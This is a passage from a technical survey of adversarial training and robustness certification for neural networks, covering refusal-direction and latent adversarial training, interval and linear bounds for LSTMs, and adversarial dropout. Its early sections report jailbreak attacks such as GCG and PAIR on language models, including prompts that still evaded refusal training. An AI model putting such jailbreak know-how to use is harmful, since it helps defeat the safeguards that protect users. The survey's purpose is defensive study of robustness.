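| Latent perturbations | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal direction | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 1 |

Training without the refusal direction protected best against PAIR, and almost as well against GCG as the methods that search for a worst-case perturbation. It also led by a wide margin when the attack removed the direction at test time, as expected, because that attack closely resembles the training. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, it had the lowest attack success rates for both GCG and PAIR. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than one point on all three models. The comparison with latent perturbations is inexact because Yu and colleagues used a model that another team had already trained.

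The method uses much less computation than R2D2, though the reduction is smaller than the reported factor of 1,700, which counts only forward passes. The factor is about 1,030 when backward passes are included. Compared with an eleven-pass search, the method needs about a ninth as many passes.

If a model's tendency to refuse also depends on directions orthogonal to $r^{(\ell)}$, however, training never perturbs them. Yu and colleagues give examples of GCG prompts that still worked, including one that got the model to answer in Italian and another in slang. They suggest that the harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform in language and style. More varied requests might well help with these cases, but the method would still need examples of the behaviour to compute a direction, and these aren't available when the trigger is unknown.

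### Searching on a smaller model

He and colleagues keep the PGD search but run it on a cheaper copy of the model. They start with a language model that they have turned into a text classifier. The copy omits a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward networks. To choose which neurons to keep, they give each neuron $j$ in layer ℓ the score

$$s_{\ell,j} = \sum_{\text{examples, tokens}} \left|\, a_{\ell,j}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{\ell,j}} \right|$$

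where $a_{\ell,j}$ is the neuron's activation. A neuron scores highly if it is both active and influential on the loss. Eight PGD steps on the smaller copy produce a latent perturbation, and the full model then trains against it.

They also reduce what training has to change. The original weights stay fixed, and a small trainable module corrects the hidden states at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh)$$

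The rows of $R$ span a 64-dimensional subspace, so the module can only change the part of $h$ in that subspace. Correcting the last token alone was not enough, because attention could carry the effects of perturbations at earlier tokens into the last one. In an experiment with Pythia-1.4B, extending the correction from one token to 20 reduced GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%.

The table compares this method with ordinary latent adversarial training on IMDB reviews. Both attacks append ten tokens to a review. The random attack draws them at random up to 500 times. Computation is in trillions of operations per training step.

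| Model | GCG, latent training (%) | GCG, cheaper method (%) | Random, latent training (%) | Random, cheaper method (%) | Computation, latent training | Computation, cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 167.0 | 139.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10 | 26 | 6 | 38 | 66.4 | 39.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14 | 33 | 1 | 14 | 28.6 | 19.6 |

Without any defence, GCG succeeded on at least 97% of the reviews, so the lower-compute method provides real protection. However, GCG still succeeded about two to seven times as often as after ordinary latent training. The lower-compute method reduces computation by 29.6% on average. On the two models that He and colleagues timed, each step took 13% and 32% less time, and peak memory fell by 74% and 57%.

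Part of the reduction in compute on Qwen comes from a different choice of layer. The lower-compute method perturbed layer 18, while ordinary latent training perturbed layer 8, which required longer backward passes. He and colleagues' formula gives about 59 trillion operations for ordinary latent training at layer 18, compared with 66 trillion at layer 8.

The Pythia experiments separated the effects of the two changes. GCG's success rate was 14% with ordinary latent training, 26% with the small module and a search on the full model, and 33% with the small module and a search on the smaller copy. With only 100 attacked reviews, the difference between 26% and 33% could easily be chance. On a spam dataset, however, searching on the smaller copy gave better protection than searching on the full model, with a success rate of 8% instead of 26%.

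Omitting more neurons from the copy made the training almost useless. With half of them omitted, GCG succeeded on 89% of the film reviews, almost as often as with no defence. The choice of neurons mattered just as much, since GCG succeeded on 95% when a random quarter was omitted. The search still returned perturbations of the permitted size, but training on them evidently did little to prepare the full model for a real attack.

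He et al. support the method with a theorem that bounds the loss of search quality by the combined scores of the omitted neurons. The proof assumes that the smaller copy's gradients equal the full model's gradients with the omitted neurons left out, which is a large part of what needs to be proved. It also requires every omitted neuron to have an activation above some minimum, but selecting neurons by score tends to omit inactive ones. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, though so far they cover only classifiers.

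### Telling a robust model from a weak search

A search may find few failures because the search itself is too weak, and the simplest way to check is to run more steps. A search with eight steps may have stopped while the loss was still rising. A plot of the loss against the number of steps shows when the loss has leveled off and the search can stop. The number of steps used in training is a poor guide to how many are needed, because the model has had thousands of batches in which to adapt to exactly that search.

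Restarts address a different failure, where the loss levels off at a low local maximum. The relevant measure is the share of examples for which at least one restart succeeds, since an attacker needs only one successful perturbation. If that share is still growing over the last few restarts, the search has not finished.

Increasing the perturbation budget can reveal that a search is failing. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so the true worst-case loss can never fall as the budget grows. A search that finds a lower loss with a larger budget is missing the worst case. At a large enough radius, the balls around the hidden states of two examples with different labels overlap, and the model must misclassify at least one of the examples at any shared point. An attack that finds no error on either example at that radius is too weak to be informative.

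One should also compare the search with attacks that don't use the model's gradients. In He and colleagues' results for Qwen, GCG succeeded on 26% of the reviews after the model was trained with the method that uses less compute, but random suffixes of the same length succeeded on 38%, even though GCG evaluated up to 1,280 candidates per review and the random attack at most 500. The GCG figure is therefore well below the true worst case, and anyone who had run only GCG would have overestimated the model's robustness.

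Perturbations transferred from another model can reveal the same problem. If perturbations computed on the model before adversarial training do more damage than those computed on the trained model, the trained model's gradients are not leading the search to the worst case. For hidden states, the two models need a common origin, because the same vector can represent something different in a model trained separately. He and colleagues' smaller copy meets this condition, and so does an earlier checkpoint from the same training run.

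Sometimes the accuracy figures alone show that a search failed. Leaving the input unchanged is always within the budget, so a competent search can never produce higher accuracy under attack than on clean data. The PGD attack on Qi and colleagues' S4 model failed this test, since the model did far better on attacked digits than on clean ones.

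## Proving an upper bound on the worst case

A search such as PGD can find a damaging perturbation, but it can't prove that none exists. That proof requires an upper bound on the worst case. To compute one, a program starts with a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every hidden state a perturbation within the budget can produce. It then computes a shape that is guaranteed to contain every resulting state at the next layer or time step, and repeats this until it reaches the output. If the right label has the highest score everywhere in the final shape, the calculation certifies that no perturbation within the budget can change the decision. If a wrong label has the highest score somewhere in the shape, the result is inconclusive, because the shape also contains outputs that no perturbation produces.

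### Interval bounds

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each coordinate its own interval. A linear layer with weights $W$ maps the centre of the box as usual and multiplies the half-widths by $|W|$, the matrix of absolute values. An increasing function such as tanh maps the endpoints of each interval to the endpoints of the new one. When two intervals are multiplied, the smallest and largest possible values are among the four products of their endpoints, so a gate between 0.4 and 0.6 times a cell value between −1 and 2 lies between −0.6 and 1.2. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, added this product rule and one for softmax, which made intervals usable for LSTMs and attention.

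Intervals are cheap but often far too wide. Suppose $x$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, and a model computes

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = h_1 - 0.5x$$

Then $h_2$ is $0.5x$, so its true range is ±0.05. Interval arithmetic gives ±0.1 for $h_1$ and ±0.05 for $0.5x$, and combines them as if $h_1$ could be at its highest while $x$ is at its lowest. The result is ±0.15, three times as wide as the true range, because the intervals don't record that both terms contain the same $x$.

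In a recurrent model, all coordinates of the state depend on the same earlier inputs, so this error recurs at every step. For example, suppose each step rotates a two-coordinate state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%. If both coordinates start within ±0.1, both are within ±0.035 after ten steps. Interval arithmetic multiplies the half-width by $0.9\sqrt{2} \approx 1.27$ at each step and ends at ±1.12, which is 32 times too wide. A stable model can therefore look unstable, because the bound grows even as the perturbation shrinks.

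### Training a model to suit its bounds

One remedy is to change the model. Jia and colleagues tested film-review classifiers against an attacker who could replace every word with a similar one, typically chosen from up to eight neighbours. The median IMDB review had $10^{31}$ possible versions. They drew a box around the vectors of the words allowed at each position and minimised

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta) + \kappa\,L_{\text{up}}(\theta)$$

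where $L_{\text{up}}$ is the interval bound on the worst loss and κ sets its weight. Unlike a low loss under a search, a low $L_{\text{up}}$ on an example guarantees that its worst-case loss is low too.

The table gives the accuracy of an LSTM and a convolutional network on 1,000 test reviews. The true accuracy under the worst substitutions is between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under a genetic algorithm's attack.

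| Training | LSTM, certified (%) | LSTM, under attack (%) | Convolutional, certified (%) | Convolutional, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| With random substitutions | 0.0 | 33.0 | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| With interval bounds | 63.0 | 64.7 | 74.2 | 75.0 |

After interval training, the two figures for each model are less than two points apart, so the overall bound is at most slightly loose. Part of the improvement came from a trainable layer that moved the word vectors so that boxes fitted them more closely. Without this layer, the convolutional network never got above 52.2% certified accuracy on development data. Interval training lowered that network's clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, and training took two to four times as long. Checking the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

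The LSTM did worse than the convolutional network, and Jia and colleagues suggest that its long chain of computation amplifies the slack in the bounds. To test whether interval training could still teach an LSTM to remember, they built a toy task in which the label indicates whether the first and last words of a sequence match. The attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. An LSTM with a 300-dimensional state, trained on 4,000 sequences of 3 to 10 words, reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences.

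I think the model can only do this by keeping the first word in a part of the state that later words barely affect. A model that is stable in Miller and Hardt's sense would eventually forget that word, so a model can evidently be robust to some inputs without forgetting all of them.

### Linear bounds

Another remedy is to track what the terms share. Linear bounds enclose each quantity between two linear functions of earlier quantities, and the program substitutes these functions backwards until only the inputs remain. In the small example, substituting $h_1 = x$ gives $h_2 = 0.5x$ and the exact range of ±0.05. The bounds on the rotating state are also exact. Slack now enters only at the nonlinear functions. The program replaces each of these with one line above it and one below, over the range of values it can receive.

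Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, applied this to recurrent classifiers. For a simple recurrent network with input weights $W_x$, the backward substitution bounds the score of label $j$ by

$$F_j \le \Lambda_0 h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \Lambda_k W_x x_k + \varepsilon \sum_{k=1}^{m} \|\Lambda_k W_x\|_q + \beta$$

Here $h_0$ is the initial state, the $x_k$ are the clean inputs, and β collects the constants. The row $\Lambda_k$ contains the coefficients accumulated by step $k$ of the substitution, which uses the upper line where a coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The ε term is the most that changing the inputs can add when each may move by up to ε, and $q$ is 2 when the budget limits Euclidean length. A matching formula gives a lower bound. The program certifies the example if the right label's lower bound is above every other label's upper bound, and it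 uses binary search to find the largest ε that passes.

An LSTM is harder to bound because it multiplies quantities that both vary. At each step, a memory cell multiplies the forget gate by the old cell value, the input gate by the new content, and the output gate by the tanh of the cell. Each product is a curved surface over two variables, so a line can't bound it. Ko and colleagues instead bounded it between two planes, which they fitted by gradient descent. This was slow, with 16 GPUs taking about four hours to certify 1,000 examples for LSTMs with four time steps, and a day for those with 14.

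The experiments used LSTMs that read each handwritten digit as a few frames. The table compares the average certified radius with the average size of perturbation that an attack needed to succeed. Both are Euclidean lengths per frame.

| Time steps | Units | Certified radius | Attack radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.232 | 1.332 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.249 | 1.938 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0.140 | 1.073 | 7.7 |
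| 14 | 32 | 0.059 | 0.909 | 15.3 |

The smallest harmful perturbation is somewhere between the certified radius and the attack radius. With 32 units, going from 4 steps to 14 reduces the attack radius by about a third but the certified radius by three-quarters. Most of that difference is probably slack accumulating in the bound, although an attack that gets weaker on longer sequences would produce the same pattern.

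Slack also makes it harder to compare inputs by their certificates. When Ko and colleagues certified one pen movement at a time in drawings of digits, later movements tended to have larger certified radii. They attribute this to the fact that an early movement shifts everything drawn after it. But the bound for an early movement also passes through more time steps, and the extra slack would shrink its radius even if the model were equally sensitive to early and late movements.

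### Refining a bound that fails

The tightest plane for each product doesn't necessarily give the tightest bound on the decision. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a single LSTM cell whose input is between −1.2 and 1.2. The second output exceeds the first by at least 0.10 over that range, so the decision never changes. But the tightest planes prove only that the difference is at least −0.11, which isn't enough to certify the decision.

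PROVER, a verifier by Ryou and colleagues, fits a plane to sampled points by linear programming, then shifts it until it is also valid between the samples. It computes several valid planes for each product and takes a weighted average of them. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to suit the example, and this certifies the cell. If the search finds poor weights, the certificate is weaker but still correct. Ryou and colleagues used PROVER to certify speech classifiers, including the steps that turn sound into frequencies, and found POPQORN too slow for that.

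Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start from POPQORN's bounds. If these are too loose to certify the input, they pick an influential neuron whose input could be either negative or positive and bound the two cases separately. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it is exactly linear in each case. Tanh is still curved in each case, but straight lines bound it more tightly. In their worked example, the lower bound on the right label's score is 0.18 and the upper bound on a rival's is 0.21, so the certificate fails. After one split, the bounds are 0.23 and 0.19 in one case and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The certificate now succeeds because the right label's lower bound is above the rival's upper bound in both cases.

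Splitting early neurons helps most, because the improvement carries through all later steps. But each split can double the number of cases, so Lin and Hong allowed at most 31 refinements per configuration. They tested simple recurrent networks with 16 to 128 units on sequences of 8 to 45 steps, and LSTMs with 4 to 32 units on 1 to 7 steps. They used 50 examples from each dataset and limited the perturbation at each step to a maximum Euclidean length, which they varied from 0.005 to 0.1.

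Refinement helped less as sequences got longer. For tanh networks with 16 units reading CIFAR-10 photographs, it succeeded in 35 of 50 cases where the basic method had failed at 8 steps, and in 16 of 50 at 32 steps. For LSTMs with 32 units and 7 steps, it succeeded in 8 of 50. These counts are a poor measure of how much the certified radius grew. The test raised the budget by 0.001 at a time until the basic method failed, then tried refinement at that budget, so a success may add very little to the radius.

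### A semidefinite bound and the initial state

The methods above certify one example at a time. A Lipschitz constant covers all inputs at once, by limiting how much the output can change for a change of a given size. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, bound it for simple recurrent networks, and they count the initial hidden state as an input:

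$$\|\Delta y_N\|^2 \le L^2\left(\|\Delta x\|^2 + \|\Delta h_0\|^2\right)$$

where $y_N$ is the output after $N$ steps and $\Delta x$ covers all the inputs together. Their method relies on the slope of tanh being between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by $\Delta v$, its output therefore changes by some $\Delta\varphi$ with

$$\Delta\varphi\,(\Delta\varphi - \Delta v) \le 0$$

Each neuron has one such inequality at each step. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation over matrices, weights these inequalities and finds the smallest $L^2$ that can be proved from them. The gates of an LSTM multiply two varying quantities, so this inequality doesn't cover them.

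Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks to predict water levels in three connected tanks and compared the bound with the largest change that a gradient search could produce. The bound was less than 1% above the search result for one step and about 30% above it for long sequences of up to 100 steps. This gap is much smaller than POPQORN's, but the tasks differ, and the training kept the largest singular value of the recurrent weights below 1, so perturbations always faded. Random sampling underestimated the constant even with ten million pairs of inputs, and the error was larger for longer sequences.

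The constant was largest for short sequences and levelled off after about ten steps, because errors in the initial state had faded by then. The one-number model from earlier, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.2\,x_t$, behaves the same way. Its constant is 0.54 after one step and 0.23 after ten, when the initial state contributes almost nothing. A controller that restarts its model every few steps does so before the initial error has faded, so a robustness figure that assumes a perfect initial state can be seriously misleading for it.

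### Starting from a hidden state

Apart from the semidefinite bound, all these certificates cover changes to the inputs or their embeddings. The same calculation can start at a hidden state, however. In the linear bound, $h_0$ already appears with its own coefficients $\Lambda_0$. If the state may move by up to ρ, the upper bound rises by

$$\rho\,\|\Lambda_0\|_q$$

once the program has also widened the range of each neuron to allow for the push. To certify a perturbation in the middle of a sequence, one runs the model on clean inputs up to that step and treats the state there as $h_0$. For an LSTM, the output state and the cell state each get their own term.

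A certificate for the hidden state should often be easier to obtain than one for the inputs, since the bounds pass only through the remaining steps. It also covers a different kind of attack. In the toy task of Jia and colleagues, the attacker could change the middle words but not the stored memory of the first word. A large enough change to the hidden state could replace that memory with the memory of a different word.

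### The distance to language models

The certified models are tiny. The largest LSTM in the POPQORN experiments has 128 units, or about 170,000 weights if each frame is a quarter of the image. Llama-3-8B, which is small by current standards, has nearly 50,000 times as many weights.

Attention also creates slack. The interval rule for softmax computes the upper bound on an attention weight by setting that weight's score to the top of its range and all the others to the bottom. Suppose 1,000 tokens have equal scores and each score can move by 1 in either direction. The upper bound on each weight is then about 0.0073, so the bounds add up to about 7.3, although real attention weights add up to 1. A deep transformer would repeat this error at every layer. Jia and colleagues certified 72.4% of test examples for a small attention model that compares two sentences, but they trained the model for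 certification and let the attacker change only one of the sentences.

A language model also generates text, whereas these certificates concern a single label or a numerical forecast. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could give useful guarantees for tasks such as translation, where each output word becomes part of the input for the next. Proving a bound for a chat model would also require defining which answers count as failures.

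## Comparisons in recurrent networks and small encoders

Certificates cover only very small models, so most of the evidence on where to perturb comes from experiments that compare several ways of training the same network. In *Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Park, Song and colleagues (2019) compared training an LSTM with perturbed embeddings to training it with a perturbed recurrent state. They used IMDB and Elec, a set of Amazon reviews of electronic products, and kept most of Miyato and colleagues' settings.

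### One mask for the whole sequence

Dropout is a standard training method that switches off a random selection of units, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. In a recurrent network, a new selection at every time step disrupts the memory. Variational dropout avoids this by using one mask for the whole sequence. For a simple recurrent network, and leaving out a constant rescaling, the update becomes

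$$h_t = \varphi\big(W_x x_t + W(m \circ h_{t-1}) + b\big)$$

where the mask $m$ has a 0 for each unit that is off and a 1 for each unit that is on.

Adversarial dropout looks for the mask that changes the output most while switching off only a few units. Park and colleagues' LSTM had 1,024 units, and the mask could change at most 4% of them, or about 40. They measured the change in output by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the final outputs of the full and masked networks, and added it to the ordinary training loss.

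There are more than $10^{70}$ possible masks of this size, so the program can't try them all. It first lets the entries of the mask take any value between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to compute a gradient. The influence score of unit $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{\partial D}{\partial m_i} = \sum_u \frac{\partial D}{\partial \hat h_{u,i}}\, h_{u,i}, \qquad \hat h_u = m \circ h_u$$

where $u$ runs over the time steps. A unit has a large score if it is both active and influential, added up over the whole text. The program ranks the units by how much it expects the divergence to rise if it flips their entries, and flips them in that order until it reaches the limit.

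As in virtual adversarial training, the gradient is zero when the two outputs are identical, so the search has to start from a point where they differ. In the image experiments, Park and colleagues started from a mask with one randomly chosen unit switched off. In the text experiments, random dropout on the embeddings already made the two outputs differ.

Flipping one unit can change the influence of the others. Suppose the score for the right label is

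$$0.8\,m_1 + 0.6\,m_2 - 0.4\,m_1 m_2 + 0.3\,m_3$$

and the adversary may switch off two units. Units 1 and 2 partly duplicate each other. With all three on, the score is 1.3, and switching off a single unit lowers it by 0.4, 0.2 or 0.3. The greedy method switches off units 1 and 3, which leaves 0.6. If the program recomputes the influences after switching off unit 1, it finds that unit 2 now contributes 0.6, switches that off next and leaves only 0.3. Park and colleagues therefore divide the budget into $K$ equal parts and recompute the scores before spending each part. The cost grows in proportion to $K$, and they tried only 1 and 2.

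### Results on reviews

The table gives test errors averaged over five runs, with a spread of about 0.04 to 0.12 points for each entry. In the two-mask row, training penalises differences between the outputs under two random masks.

| Training | IMDB error (%) | Elec error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without these methods | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Embeddings, adversarial | 6.30 | 5.65 |
| Embeddings, virtual adversarial | 5.91 | 5.61 |
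| Recurrent state, one random mask | 7.04 | 6.11 |
| Recurrent state, two random masks | 6.35 | 5.79 |
| Last state only, adversarial mask | 6.47 | 5.78 |
| Recurrent state, adversarial mask, $K=1$ | 6.16 | 5.62 |
| Recurrent state, adversarial mask, $K=2$ | 6.01 | 5.60 |
| Recurrent mask ($K=2$) and virtual adversarial | 5.69 | 5.62 |

Recurrent masks did better than adversarial training on embeddings, but virtual adversarial training is the fairer comparison because it also penalises changes in the output and needs no labels. It did slightly better than recurrent masks on IMDB and about the same on Elec.

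Combining them reduced the error on IMDB from 5.91% to 5.69%, which suggests that the model learns somewhat different things from the two perturbations. On Elec, however, the combination was no better than recurrent masks alone. Miyato and colleagues had reported a lower error on Elec, 5.40%, by combining adversarial and virtual adversarial training on the embeddings. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Park and colleagues removed some duplicate reviews from the training data.

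Much of the benefit of the recurrent masks came from making the outputs agree, which helped even when the masks were random. Using two random masks instead of one reduced the IMDB error by 0.69 points, and replacing the random masks with the best adversarial one reduced it by another 0.34 points.

Park and colleagues suggest a theoretical reason for this last improvement. They prove that their penalty is an upper bound on the corresponding penalties for random masks. This is unsurprising because the worst mask in a set does at least as much damage as the average one. The proof requires the random masks to stay within the adversary's budget. In the image experiments, the adversary could change only three of 100 units, while the random masks switched off each unit with probability 0.1, so fewer than one random mask in a hundred would meet this requirement. A larger penalty also does not necessarily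 produce a lower test error, so the bound doesn't explain the ranking.

Adversarial dropout also improved language modelling, which has an output at every step. With a limit of 6%, test perplexity fell from 58.3 to 56.4 on one standard corpus and from 65.8 to 63.4 on another. Training with two random masks had already reached 56.8 and 64.1.

### Clean error and resistance to attack

All these figures are for unaltered text. Park and colleagues did not test the review classifiers against attacks on words, embeddings or hidden states, so the study doesn't show which defence resists attack better.

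The experiment closest to a robustness test used an LSTM with 100 units that read handwritten digits one pixel at a time. It applied 500 random masks and 500 adversarial masks to the trained networks. The adversarial masks reduced accuracy more than the random ones in networks trained with variational dropout. Networks trained with adversarial dropout did better under both kinds of mask. The adversarial masks were also spread evenly over their units, whereas in the other networks they kept selecting the same few. This is evidence of robustness to masks, but the test used the same kind of mask as the training.

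A mask is also a very different perturbation from an added vector. Switching off a unit adds $-h_i$ to it, so the size of the change depends on the unit's value. Masking 40 units of an LSTM's output state changes the state by about 6.3 in Euclidean norm if those units are close to their limits of −1 or 1, but by only 0.32 if they are all at 0.05. A mask can set a value of −0.9 to zero, but it can't change it to 0.9 or make a small change to every unit at once, as an added vector could. A 4% mask therefore has no fixed equivalent as an additive budget.

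### Perturbing only the last vector

Masks on the last hidden state were the least effective of the adversarial masks. One likely reason is that such a mask acts only once, while a recurrent mask acts at every step and can therefore intervene much more under the same 4% limit. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in image classifiers, where their best results with hidden-layer perturbations never involved the final hidden layer. They argued that the layer above it is too simple to learn to resist the perturbations. This argument applies less directly to the model used by Park and colleagues, which has a hidden layer of 30 units between the LSTM and the final classification.

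The perturbation has little to do with the recurrent network in the simplest case. In *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2018) used an LSTM with attention to predict whether a share price would rise or fall. They added the perturbation to the final vector $e$, partly because computing gradients back through all the time steps would have been slow. The prediction is the sign of $\hat y = w \cdot e + b$, and the loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - y\hat y)$, where $y$ is 1 or −1.

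Because the prediction is linear in $e$, one gradient step finds the exact worst perturbation of length ε. It lowers $y\hat y$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|$, and the adversarial loss is

$$\max(0,\; 1 + \varepsilon\|w\| - y\hat y)$$

for every example whose clean loss is above zero. This is the ordinary loss with a wider margin. Apart from its sign, the perturbation has the same direction for every example, and it contains no information about which earlier days affected the prediction. Feng and colleagues report an average relative improvement in accuracy of 3.11% over the previous best method. That method used a different network, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbation.

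### Perturbing attention scores

In a recurrent network with attention, perturbations can be added between the hidden states and the final vector. In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2020) used a bidirectional LSTM that produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. The model gives each word a score $\tilde a_t$, turns the scores into weights $a_t$ that add up to 1, and classifies the weighted average $\sum_t a_t h_t$. Their method computes a vector $r$ of length at most ε with one gradient step on the loss and adds it to the scores.

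This perturbation is much more restricted than one applied directly to the hidden states. It has one number per word and can only reweight existing states, so however large it is, the result is still an average of those states. This may explain why the models' performance hardly changed as Kitada and Iyatomi raised ε as high as 30, while performance after embedding-space training got worse. They caution that perturbation budgets for attention scores and embeddings are hard to compare directly.

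They tested on ten datasets and reported F1 scores or accuracy on clean text. The table shows five of them. SST contains sentences from film reviews, bAbI task 2 asks questions that require two facts from a short story, CNN asks about news articles, and SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | No perturbation | Embeddings, adversarial | Attention, random | Attention, adversarial | Attention, "interpretable" |
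|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 79.27 | 79.61 | 81.90 | 81.72 | 82.20 |
| IMDB | 88.77 | 89.65 | 89.79 | 90.00 | 90.21 |
| CNN | 64.95 | 65.67 | 65.78 | 65.93 | 66.17 |
| bAbI task 2 | 45.10 | 79.50 | 80.60 | 82.30 | 85.40 |
| SNLI | 78.64 | 79.03 | 79.23 | 79.19 | 79.32 |

Adding random noise to the attention scores worked better than adversarial training on the embeddings for nine of the ten datasets and tied on the other, where both reached 100%. It also slightly outperformed ordinary adversarial attention training on SST and SNLI. Where the perturbation was applied seems to have mattered more here than finding the worst perturbation, although the differences are often small and the results table doesn't include the variation between runs.

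The small number of attention scores probably narrows the gap between random noise and worst-case perturbations. The average SST sentence has 18 words, with one attention score each. If the loss is roughly linear, a worst-case perturbation of these scores is only about $\sqrt{18} \approx 4$ times as effective as a typical random one of the same norm. With embeddings of 300 numbers per word, the factor would be about 73.

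Random and adversarial perturbations did differ in their effect on the correlation between a word's attention weight and its gradient-based importance. On SST, Kitada and Iyatomi found that random noise lowered this correlation from 0.652 to 0.531, while adversarial training raised it to 0.852.

The last column of the table is for a variant that is supposed to exaggerate the differences in attention between words. It writes the perturbation of each score as $r_t = \alpha_t \cdot \tilde d_t$, where $\tilde d_t$ is a vector of length 1 that contains the scaled differences between word $t$'s score and all the others. The search then adjusts the weights $\alpha_t$. But if $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, one gradient step from $\alpha = 0$ gives

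$$\alpha_t = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_t}{\|g\|}\,\tilde d_t, \qquad r_t = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_t}{\|g\|}\,(\tilde d_t \cdot \tilde d_t) = \varepsilon\,\frac{g_t}{\|g\|}$$

which is exactly the ordinary perturbation. The better results must therefore have another cause. The program may start from other values of α, for example, or the weight updates may use gradients that pass through $\tilde d_t$. A different choice of ε or plain chance could also account for the smaller gains.

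*Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) later extended the method to unlabelled text. The 2020 results are for clean text, although both papers have "robust" in their titles, and the tests with larger ε measure how sensitive the training is to ε.

*Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to transformers, using masks as adversarial dropout does. It works with BERT, a transformer encoder that outputs one vector per token. At each layer, a small component blocks attention between selected pairs of tokens. It is trained to change the model's output while blocking as few pairs as possible. In the phrase "a smile on your face", for example, it stopped "on" from attending to "smile", the word that indicates the positive sentiment. The attention from a blocked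 pair goes to other tokens, whereas a unit that dropout switches off is simply removed. The average score on seven tasks, again measured on clean text, rose from 76.4 to 77.6 for BERT and from 79.7 to 81.0 for RoBERTa, a stronger encoder of the same kind.

### Separating placement from objective

Park and colleagues' results show that the objective used to find a perturbation can matter at least as much as where the perturbation enters the model. On IMDB, with the perturbation on the embeddings, switching from the adversarial to the virtual adversarial objective reduced the error by 0.38 points. Moving the perturbation from the embeddings to the recurrent masks, while still comparing outputs, changed the error by only 0.09 points. Some of the larger difference may come from the unlabelled reviews that the virtual method can use.

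The linear model from earlier shows how two objectives can select different perturbations from the same ball. The lower layer doubles the first embedding coordinate and divides the second by ten. Suppose the output is now $5h_2$ and the perturbation budget is 0.5. Spending the whole budget on the second embedding coordinate changes the output most, by 0.25, but moves the hidden state by only 0.05. The hidden state moves most, by 1.0, when the whole budget goes to the first coordinate, which leaves the output unchanged.

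CreAT, short for contextualised representation-adversarial training, combines these two objectives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, developed it after finding that embedding perturbations sometimes fooled BERT's final classifier while hardly changing the vectors from the encoder. CreAT still perturbs only the embeddings $x$, but chooses

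$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_F \le \varepsilon}\; L(x+\delta, y) - \tau\, S\big[h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $h$ is the encoder's final output and $S$ is cosine similarity. A larger τ gives more weight to moving the representation, and τ = 0 gives ordinary embedding-space adversarial training. The weight update counts the clean and adversarial losses equally.

Cosine similarity is at its maximum when δ is zero, so here too the search must start from a nonzero δ for the second term to affect the first step. This matters because Wu and colleagues used a single step on nearly every task.

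They fine-tuned BERT on seven tasks with a budget of 0.1.

| Task | Ordinary training | Embedding-space adversarial training | CreAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 84.3 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| QQP (matching questions) | 71.6 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| WNUT (finding names) | 48.6 | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| DREAM (dialogue) | 63.0 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 39.4 | 36.0 | 40.5 |
| AlphaNLI (common sense) | 65.2 | 64.9 | 67.0 |
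| RACE (reading) | 65.3 | 63.0 | 68.0 |

CreAT scored almost the same as embedding-space training on the first three tasks and 2.1 to 5.0 points higher on the other four. Across the last five tasks, ordinary training averaged 56.3, embedding-space training 55.5 and CreAT 58.3.

Part of the gap on HellaSwag may come from the step size. FreeLB, another embedding-space method, scored 36.6 there with steps of 0.1 and 39.8 with steps of 0.001. Wu and colleagues say they tuned the step size, but the score of 36.0 for ordinary embedding-space training is suspiciously close to FreeLB's result with the larger step. CreAT did well with steps of 0.1 on every dataset, which is a practical advantage.

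The best evidence that the objective matters comes from an experiment that varied only the objective. On DREAM, accuracy was 64.0% when the search maximised the loss alone, 65.0% when it only moved the representation, and 66.4% when it did both. On MNLI, the figures were 85.2%, 83.5% and 85.3%. Plain BERT scored 84.3% on MNLI, so moving only the representation was worse than no adversarial training. This result is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' claim that the benefit of adversarial training necessarily comes from making the representation robust.

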